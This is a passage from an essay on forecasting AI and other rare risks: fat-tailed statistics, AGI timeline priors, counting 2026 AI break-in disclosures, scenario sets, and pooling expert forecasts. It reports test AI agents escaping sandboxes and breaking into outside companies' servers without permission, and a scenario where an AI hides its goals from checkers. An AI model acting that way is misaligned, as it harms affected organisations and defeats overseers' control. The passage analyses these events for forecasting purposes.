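With those values, an epidemic on the list had a 6.7% chance of killing more than ten million people, close to the observed share of five in 72. The formula gives a 0.6% chance of more than 500 million deaths, a toll that no epidemic has reached. That figure depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. Changing ξ by one standard error, with β unchanged, moves it to 0.1% or 1.4%.

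The average death toll cannot be infinite, because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, lay at infinity. This hardly changed the recorded death tolls. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale, converted back and got an average of 7 million deaths, against 4.9 million in the raw data. To allow for bad records, they repeated the estimate thousands of times, altering every death toll by up to 20% or dropping up to seven epidemics, and the tail parameter stayed above 1.

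These checks varied the data but not the kind of curve. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same epidemics with a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, and found that it explained them equally well. A power law, the kind of tail that Cirillo and Taleb had claimed, did about as well only for the 21 largest. Corral also found that the estimated tail grew thinner as he raised the threshold, whereas the estimate would stay stable if the data followed a true power law.

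The dispute affects the average more than the probabilities. Corral's curve gives about a 0.5% chance of more than 500 million deaths, well within the uncertainty around Cirillo and Taleb's 0.6%. Its average is finite, at about 25 million deaths, but more than half of that comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than the world contains. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) advised against basing decisions about such risks on an expected average or a point estimate. His advice about averages is sound here, since two curves that fit the same data give such different ones.

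There is no comparable list of AI disasters to fit a tail to, so forecasts of deaths from AI, such as those by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (a repeated survey of experts and others), have to rely on judgment.

### How long a quiet period must last

Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether a danger has declined. Large wars between states have been relatively rare since 1945, and some scholars see a lasting change. Clauset (2018) asked in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* whether chance could explain the pattern.

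One study used records of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, and called a war large if its battle deaths put it in the top quarter, above about 26,600. Large wars began once every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and once every 12.8 years from 1940. To simulate a world in which the odds of a war being large never changed, the study kept the starting date of every war and drew its size at random from the 95 recorded sizes. In 62% of the simulated histories, a stretch of at least 64 years had no more than five large wars, making it at least as quiet as the real period from 1940 to 2003.

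Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Even with no large wars after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner. His model also gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, likewise concludes that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically meaningful.

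That conclusion is too strong if it means that the risk has not changed. Clauset's test would probably have missed a halving of the rate of large wars, and he claimed only that any change could not have been dramatic. A defence ministry might not need to know whether the rate has fallen, because the chance of at least one large war in twenty years is 96% at the earlier rate and 79% at the later one, both high enough to justify preparing. Missing a change matters more to a government that wants to know whether a new AI safety rule has worked. If serious accidents are rare and vary greatly in size, a few quiet years after the rule are very weak evidence that it worked.

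### A prior for the arrival of AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule of succession to an event with no past cases, the arrival of AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that could do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much labour and computing had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived.

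After 64 years of research without AGI, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The results also depended on the length of each trial. The chance for the first decade would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

His solution was to make the hidden choices explicit. The user picks the date from which to count, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and a number of "virtual successes" that controls how quickly failures lower that chance. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

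1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson kept v at 1 but set N at 300, within a range of 100 to 1,000. He based the range on several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all of his arguments from these reference classes fairly weak.

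With an N of 300, 64 years without AGI give a chance of 1/364 for the next year and about 4% by 2036. Those 64 years lowered the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, so the result came mainly from the choice of 300. When Davidson defined trials by researchers' work or by computing power instead of by years, the same starting assumptions gave 8% and 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so a constant chance per trial meant a rising chance per year. He gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI would never arrive, and allowed some weight for a later starting date. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave between 1% and 18%.

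A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", so its probability is meaningless. Davidson had argued that the trials need not be taken literally, because the model amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. That answers the objection to the word "trial", but the user still has to choose the distribution. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued for an earlier arrival, on the grounds that more people take an interest in the date of AGI as it approaches, so anyone asking about it is probably close to its arrival. However, the same reasoning would have misled anyone who used it in the 1970s.

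A more serious weakness, which Davidson himself pointed out, is that the model leaves out all evidence of how close researchers are to AGI, which many people would consider the most important evidence. Six more years without AGI reduce the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4% to 2.6%, mostly because there is less time left. During those years, AI agents became able to break into companies' servers without human direction. The model can't incorporate that advance, because anything short of AGI still counts as a failure. Davidson intended his 8% as a starting point for people who would then consider such evidence, and by 2026 there was a great deal of it.

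### Counting AI break-ins in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the number of publicly known cases in which an AI agent under test had entered an outside organisation's systems without permission rose from none to several. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion without knowing that OpenAI was the source. Anthropic then searched its own tests and reported on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta disclosed a case soon afterwards, according to a Reuters report cited in IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own, which had happened in January (CNA, *Anthropic discloses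 fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*).

That makes six cases, but other reasonable rules for counting them would give different totals. CNA also mentions that OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI did not disclose until Reuters reported it. It is unclear whether those agents were being tested. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) covers a case from October in which the agent belonged to an independent researcher, though WorkOS, the software company affected, heard this only from a researcher who came forward. Including both cases would bring the total to eight.

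Anthropic began tests of this kind in February 2025. If the record starts then, a forecaster at the end of June 2026 had 17 months without a disclosed case. The table compares her estimates for July with those she could have made a month later and those she could have made if she had known what came out by September.

| Record | Months | Months with a case | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
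| Disclosed by the end of June | 17 | 0 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Disclosed by the end of July | 18 | 1 | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Happened by the end of June | 17 | at least 2 | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Happened by the end of July | 18 | at least 3 | 20.0% | 18.4% |

The first disclosures nearly doubled her Laplace estimate and almost tripled her Jeffreys estimate. The delay in disclosure made a bigger difference, because at least two of the 17 months that had looked quiet, January and April, contained a break-in. Counting those two months would have tripled her Laplace estimate from before the first disclosure and made her Jeffreys estimate five times as high. Strictly, she could use the disclosed record only to estimate how often companies announce break-ins, though she wanted to know how often break-ins happen.

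The cases were not independent either. Anthropic's three July cases all occurred in tests involving one outside evaluator, Irregular, and stemmed from the same misconfiguration. Irregular was also running the test in Meta's case. Six independent cases in the 20 months to September would imply a 26% chance of at least one in a given month. If the four cases linked to Irregular count as one, the chance falls to 14%, but a month with one case is then more likely to contain several.

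Counting test runs instead of months does not avoid the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. Someone who believed that none involved a break-in could have used the rule of three to put the upper bound on the break-in rate at 3 in 141,006, or about one run in 47,000. The review found six runs with a break-in, twice the bound, and four of them had hit the same organisation. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no fifth case. Four cases in 481 million is a rate about 2,500 times lower than three in 141,006. The larger total presumably includes much work in which a break-in was never likely, so the smaller one is the better guide to the risk of cybersecurity tests.

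Disclosures also cluster because one prompts a search for other cases. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official quoted in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, said that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking and that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was. A developer may have no known cases only because it has not searched its logs.

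Insurers face a similar delay. Claims can arrive months after an accident, so insurers add an estimate of the missing claims to recent totals. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case and about three to find the earliest of the others. Six cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, but with delays this long, a forecaster should not yet count August and September 2026 as quiet months.

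## Building a scenario set that can carry probabilities

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a break-in from past break-ins, but they have no past cases of a whole future, with its own technology, laws, jobs and wars. Planners who want a probability for each of several futures first need a set of scenarios for which such probabilities make sense. Most published sets of AI scenarios do not meet that standard, usually because their makers had other purposes.

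### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science, explains in unusual detail how the office developed its scenarios. It built the set quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, with help from more than 70 experts. The office started with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves and how much conflict there would be in the world. It grouped these into five *critical uncertainties*, meaning factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict: how capable AI would be, who would control it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.

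For each one, the office drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The control axis, for example, runs from large technology companies owning most systems to start-ups and open-source developers running many of them. Picking one end of each of the five axes gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

The next step was to discard combinations that made no sense, by comparing each outcome with every outcome on the other axes. Futures researchers call this *morphological analysis*. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four pairs of outcomes, so this takes 40 comparisons. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can still vary. This saves a lot of work, but one wrong judgment removes a quarter of the possibilities.

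Thirteen combinations passed the consistency test. Experts voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting. The office wrote up five as full narratives, this time allowing scores between the extremes, and dropped the other eight. No step in this process favoured the most likely futures, and voting for diversity may well favour unlikely ones. The office also chose not to include a largely favourable future, and none of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

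### No overlap and no gaps

Scenario weights should add up to 100% only if the scenarios cover every possible future without overlapping, so that exactly one must come true. Suppose a planner gives one scenario 30% and another 25%, and sees a 10% chance that the future will fit both. The chance that it fits at least one is 45%, not 55%. If there is only a 70% chance that the future will fit any scenario in the set, and the planner still scales the weights up to total 100%, a scenario with a 7% chance will get a weight of 10%.

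Calling scenarios equally plausible is not enough to give them probabilities. Wheatcroft and colleagues quote a manager at National Grid, the British energy network company, who said in 2014 that the company attached no probabilities to its scenarios but liked to think of them as equally plausible, and that together they formed an envelope containing the true future. The true future can fall inside that envelope without matching any of the scenarios, so equal plausibility does not imply a 25% probability for each of four scenarios.

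The Government Office for Science's new scenario set, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six critical uncertainties because job losses are now a separate uncertainty. Its five scenarios follow three paths for AI capability.

| Capability by 2030 | Scenario | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows; AI beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited use, few job losses, most harms contained |
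| | Open Frontier | Many developers at the frontier, widespread misuse |
| Progress continues; AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | Humans still oversee most tasks, many new jobs |
| | Transformation Economy | Large job losses, profits flow abroad |
| Progress takes off; AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | An arms race and AI systems with hidden goals |

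The office let these scenarios overlap on purpose. It expects the real future to include elements of all five, or to move from one to another, and it warns that a problem described in one may occur in the others. It also put estimates of likelihood outside the project's scope. It says it uses scenarios because, under deep uncertainty, even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and neither more data nor calculation can remove that uncertainty. It wants officials to test policies against futures that challenge their assumptions. Overlap does no harm in such tests, since a plan can fail in two similar worlds for the same reason.

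The set also has gaps. The lowest capability score still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so no scenario covers a complete stall. The office generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more, though it conceded that highly capable AI could see little use. The 2023 set did include such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use.

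The document gives its scenarios no probabilities, but it still contains judgments of likelihood. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science says it expects frontier AI development to remain highly concentrated, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The office says the findings are not predictions, but an official could reasonably conclude that it thinks Open Frontier is less likely than the other scenarios. If the office had stated a probability, readers could at least have challenged it.

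### Two other AI sets

A scenario set is easier to divide cleanly when its scenarios differ mainly in one respect. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios that differ mainly in the speed of progress. For each scenario, it estimates the longest software task that AI could complete at least half the time by mid-2030, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

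| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Length levels off at twice its 2025 value | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Length doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

These figures are points on a scale, so a world with ten-day tasks falls between Progress Slows and Progress Continues. A planner could assign that world to one scenario by drawing boundaries between the points, although where to draw them is partly arbitrary. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that each doubling would come 10% faster, a figure they called relatively arbitrary. At 30%, the accelerated future would arrive in 2027, and at 3%, it could take until 2034.

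Numbers also make it possible to rule out a scenario as new evidence arrives. The OECD paper used evidence up to October 2025 and appeared in February 2026. For that February, the Government Office for Science cites a figure of about 12 hours from METR, an AI evaluation organisation. AI performance on software tasks had therefore already passed the 2030 level in Progress Stalls. The paper tracked seven kinds of task, so progress could still stall on others, such as robotics or driving.

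Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to their four scenarios because they thought the future of AI too uncertain, and they said the scenarios did not cover every plausible future. However, the experts they consulted expected performance in 2030 to match Progress Slows or Progress Continues, which roughly ranks those two scenarios above the others, although the experts considered a much wider range plausible.

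The AI Pathways project combined scenarios and probabilities differently. In spring 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI specialists. The organisers had written four scenarios for 2030 around two areas of uncertainty. One combined the speed of AI's take-off with the number of leading actors, and the other combined cooperation between laboratories with cooperation between countries. Treated as separate yes-or-no questions, these four uncertainties would produce 16 possible worlds, which four scenarios could hardly cover.

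The project used the scenarios mainly to find good questions, so it did not need full coverage. Specialists listed and ranked developments that could push the world towards each scenario. The organisers then wrote forecasting questions about the twenty or so most important developments and the policies that might affect them. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the medians as fully authoritative. Taken together, the answers do not give a probability for any scenario.

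### Why a good story is usually unlikely

In Pause Perdures, one of the four AI Pathways scenarios, governments halt the most advanced AI development. A workshop group wrote a detailed story of how that could happen, in which OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 terrorists use a model of similar ability to blackmail politicians in five countries, and several politicians resign. Interpol uncovers the campaign, and governments unite behind a pause because of the news coverage. The United States promotes a treaty against very large training runs, China resists but then joins, and governments require chips that can be shut down remotely. Throughout the story, China stays at least five years behind, and only four actors can build a model as good as GPT-5.

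That makes about ten steps. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance. At 95% a step, it would have a 60% chance. For the story to be more likely than not, the steps would need to average above 93%. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in 2025, but China did not stay five years behind. By 2026, China led the world in open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run.

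The story has therefore failed, but the scenario may still come true, because governments could agree to a pause for other reasons. Forecasters should assign a probability to the broad outcome and treat the story as one example of how it might happen. The same applies to AI 2027, a much longer narrative about a race to build superhuman AI.

People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy, because two events can never be more probable together than either one alone. They questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion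 of Poland in the same year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

Each group saw only one version, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the first group could not have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. No individual analyst gave contradictory answers, either. Those who read about Poland may have thought of a route to a suspension that the others had missed, in which case the lower estimate was the worse one. A scenario writer can use this effect to make people notice a neglected danger, but if the same people then estimate the story's probability, their estimate is likely to be too high.

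### How the cut changes the weights

How a set is divided can change the weights people give its parts, even when it has no overlaps or gaps. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. The full list had six named causes, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus "all other problems". People who saw this list gave "all other problems" 7.8% on average. Other groups saw lists with three of the named causes removed, which should have moved those causes into "all other problems".

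| Causes missing from the list | Weight "other" should have had | Weight people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Most of the missing probability went to the causes still on the list. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, even though they knew that cars have ignition systems. The people weighting an AI scenario set have much less experience with its subject, so they will probably give an "other" category too little weight as well.

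Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed an explanation in *Support Theory*. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, or support. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B).

Listing the parts of an event brings more evidence to mind, so the event seems more likely. When Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. When the question named heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. A planner who splits "AI disaster" into cyberattacks, engineered diseases and loss of control will probably get a higher total than one who asks about it as a whole.

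People also tend to spread probabilities too evenly. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) argued that people start by dividing 100% evenly among the categories in front of them and then adjust too little. Their five studies found this effect both for separate events and for ranges of a quantity. It was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen concluded that the results could not be fully explained by people treating the list as a hint about which outcomes matter.

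In the 2026 UK set, an even split gives Take-Off 20% across the five scenarios but 33% across the three capability paths. Suppose an official believes the chance of a take-off is 10%, but moves only halfway from the even split towards that belief. She will say 15% if she sees five scenarios and 22% if she sees three paths. The same problem could affect the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's three scenarios, which differ in the speed of progress.

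### Turning the UK set into cells

We can assign probabilities to the UK scenarios only if we turn them into *cells*, which are groups of possible futures with checkable boundaries. The version below uses the office's three capability paths and, where a path has two scenarios, adds a boundary to separate them. The thresholds are illustrative.

The capability boundary needs a test, such as giving human experts and AI systems the same month-long projects from several dozen professions. Graders would compare the results without knowing who or what produced them. An AI system's score would be the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the expert's. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar benchmark that used shorter, precisely specified tasks from 44 occupations. Graders rated the AI's work as equal or better 47.6% of the time.

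| Cell | Best AI score at the end of 2030 | Second boundary | Closest UK scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | No valid score, or no more than 5 points above the best in 2026 | None | None |
| A | Below 50% | Best open-weight system more than 5 points behind | Slow Burn |
| B | Below 50% | Best open-weight system within 5 points | Open Frontier |
| C | 50% to just under 90% | UK unemployment below 8% | Augmented Growth |
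| D | 50% to just under 90% | UK unemployment 8% or higher | Transformation Economy |
| E | 90% or above | None | Take-Off |

A judge checks the "other" cell first and then works down the table, so every future belongs to exactly one cell. "Other" covers a stall, a long pause and a world where nobody can run the test. These futures are quite different, so a planner who thinks one of them is likely should give it its own cell. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest adding a "something else" scenario to sets that do not cover every future, but the car experiment is a reason to distrust a low probability for it.

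The planner can test how much the layout affects the answers. One group of forecasters could assign probabilities to all six cells at once. Another could first divide 100% among the three score bands and "other", and then split the two lower bands. An even split would give cell E 17% by the first method and 25% by the second. If the second group also gives cell E a higher probability than the first group does, the layout has probably influenced them, and the planner should report both sets of answers.

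The conversion loses much of what made the scenarios useful. Slow Burn includes a market crash in 2028, voters turning against AI and young people who depend on AI companions. Cell A contains futures with all of these and futures with none. A finance ministry that wants to know whether its plans would survive the crash still needs the story, but it can't infer the probability of the crash from cell A's weight.

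The boundaries no longer include security or international cooperation. Keeping all six of the office's axes, with only two levels on each, would produce 64 cells, and few people could give sensible weights to that many. The cells also describe a single date. A world that scores 89% in December 2030 and 91% a month later counts as C or D, although its government should be preparing for E.

In the most alarming part of Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its goals, its apparent faults seem to have been fixed, and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. A judge in 2030 could not tell that world from one in which an equally capable system was safe, so the difference cannot serve as a boundary between cells. Cell E has to include both worlds, so its weight is not the probability of losing control of AI.

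The cells also drop the scenarios' assumption about policy. The Government Office for Science wrote both sets as if the UK government would not intervene, so that officials could test possible interventions against them. In its 2023 report, the Office said it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Weights conditional on no intervention would probably never be tested, so the cells cover whatever the government does. The weight on cell D, for example, partly reflects how well forecasters expect ministers to respond to job losses.

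## Eliciting and combining scenario weights

A planner who has divided the future into cells still needs people to assign a probability to each one. How she words the question and combines the answers can matter as much as whom she asks.

### From first estimate to revised estimate

Careful elicitations mostly follow the same steps. The organisers write a question that anyone could settle from public records. They train the experts on practice questions and show them how far off their stated probabilities were. Each expert then writes down an estimate, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. The group discusses the reasons, often without knowing who gave which number, and each expert revises their estimate in private. The organisers combine the revised estimates but keep the first ones, because a group that agreed only after talking may have followed its most confident member.

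Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament tested some of these steps. *Research summary prediction polling* describes how the team split its volunteers between experimental conditions and compared their accuracy once the questions had resolved. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that a short training course and teamwork each improved accuracy.

Forecasters may still disagree after long discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months without changing each other's views much. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. The midpoint is 3.5%, but an average across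 all participants would depend on how many came from each group, and perhaps nobody in either group believes 3.5%.

Experts' answers also depend on which number they are asked for. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the researchers were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and their median answer was 20 years. The other half were asked for the chance within a fixed number of years, and their median answer for 20 years was 30%. An organiser can ask each expert both questions and point out any conflict before the experts revise their answers.

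### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the *classical model*, a way to give some experts more weight than others. Alongside the questions that matter, the organiser asks perhaps 20 test questions from the same field, whose answers are already known or soon will be. For each question, the expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, about 1 of the 20 true answers should fall below her first value, 9 between the first and second, 9 between the second and third, and 1 above the third.

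| | Below her lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above her highest value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the expected pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. To calculate it, let s be the observed share of answers in each range and p the expected share. The organiser sums s ln(s/p) over the four ranges, multiplies the total by twice the number of questions, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

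Cooke multiplied this calibration score by an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Expert B is overconfident, so her ranges may be narrow enough to earn twice expert A's information score, but expert A would still get about 70 times her weight. Organisers usually also set a minimum calibration score, and expert B would probably fall below it and get no weight.

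Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on 33 studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Performance-weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. The equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated, so most of the gain came from narrower ranges.

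For AI, the organiser could use test questions about spending, sales or benchmark scores a few months ahead. The answers would reveal an expert whose ranges are always too narrow, but they would be much weaker evidence of who understands how governments will respond to mass unemployment. Also, 20 questions about the same few months of AI progress share too many causes to count as 20 separate tests.

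### Pooling five forecasts

Suppose five forecasters give 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% to cell E, in which the best AI system at the end of 2030 matches or beats human experts on at least 90% of month-long projects. The planner could take the mean or the median. She could also convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and take the geometric mean of the odds, which for n forecasters is

G = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n).

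The pooled probability is then G/(1 + G). The last column of the table shows an adjustment called extremizing, explained below.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 19.2% | 10% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| The lowest falls to 0.1% | 19.0% | 10% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 25.2% | 10% | 14.4% | 6.4% |

The mean is the right choice if the planner believes that one of the five forecasters has the correct model but doesn't know which. It barely changes when the lowest forecast falls tenfold. It also keeps the weights of a scenario set adding up to 100%, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used it for scenarios for this reason. Medians may not add up to 100%. If three forecasters give slow, moderate and rapid progress 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70, the medians are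 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%, so the planner has to rescale them.

A median is safest when some answers may be typing errors or jokes, though it ignores how far the other forecasts lie from the middle. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, so it suits forecasters who have shown they can tell the two apart. But a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. Adamczewski could not use it on the researchers' survey because so many of the curves fitted to their answers reached 0 or 100%. He chose the median, with very low confidence that it improved on the mean.

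A pooled probability hides the disagreement in a group that has split into camps. On whether machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. A pooled 50% would make the group look unsure, when most of its members were close to certain one way or the other. He recommended showing the range of answers alongside the pooled figure, unless readers need a very short summary. His pooled estimate, which combined the questions about tasks and occupations, was a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, with the middle half of researchers' answers between 1% and 60%.

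### When to push the pool further

*Extremizing* moves a pooled forecast away from 50% by raising the odds to a power a greater than 1:

pooled probability = Gᵃ / (1 + Gᵃ).

The table extremizes with a power of 1.5. The reason to extremize is that forecasters may each hold different evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, see unrelated pieces of evidence and each arrive at 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%, which is the same as extremizing 70% with a power of 2. If both people had seen the same evidence, the right answer would still be 70%.

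Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested a formula of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it did better than several common ways of pooling. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that the best method of Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That figure is less relevant here because extremizing never moves a forecast across 50% and so cannot change it.

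For rare events, the usual extremizing formula can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 10%, and each goes up to 20% after seeing independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so someone who had both would forecast 36%. Extremizing the pooled 20% with a power of 2 gives 6%, because the formula pushes the pool away from 50% instead of away from the base rate. For cell E, the planner should leave the pool as it is, because nobody knows the base rate, no earlier scenario sets have resolved from which to estimate the power, and most AI forecasters follow the same benchmarks and papers.

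### LEAP's three scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) presented three scenarios for the end of 2030 to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). All three described what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people used it.

In the slow scenario, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee, slowly and with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI is "an effective collaborator across creative, corporate, and technical arenas". It can do almost all software jobs of up to five days, and cars can drive themselves anywhere a person could. In the rapid scenario, AI systems can compete with and surpass "the best human minds and workers". They do years of research in days, weeks or months and write novels good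 enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

FRI asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. It plans to survey the panel that December to find out. On average, the experts predicted that 28% would choose slow and 23% rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters predicted 14% for rapid, and the public predicted 26%.

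When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a forecast of a candidate's vote share does not give her chance of winning. The blogger titotal raised the point with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). By 2 December, FRI had changed its wording to say that, in the average expert's view, "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress best matches the rapid scenario.

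### What a 23% vote share can mean

Let r be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share she expects to choose it otherwise. The vote share she should expect, on average, is

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Three panelists with quite different beliefs could all have answered 23%.

| Panelist | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if not | Expected share |
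|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Second | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| Third | 0% | Any | 23% | 23% |

Only the first panelist's answer equals her probability, because she expects the panel to be unanimous and always right. The third panelist is sure progress will not be rapid but expects nearly a quarter of her colleagues to say it was.

titotal imagined a panel of 57 people, 49 of whom would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 13 of whom would choose it anyway. Someone who gave rapid progress a 23% chance should then expect about 21 votes, or 37%. (The post gives 20, a small slip.) Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress a chance of only about 0.3%.

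The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. titotal reports that FRI scored the question by squared error, which makes the average of the possible shares the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer in the same example would be the median, 13 votes. Bouchard illustrated the confusion with someone who thinks there is a 51% chance that a volcano will erupt by 2050, and who has to predict what share of volcanologists will then say it has erupted. The share will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%. Under squared error she should still say 51%, but a person who named the most likely share would say 100%.

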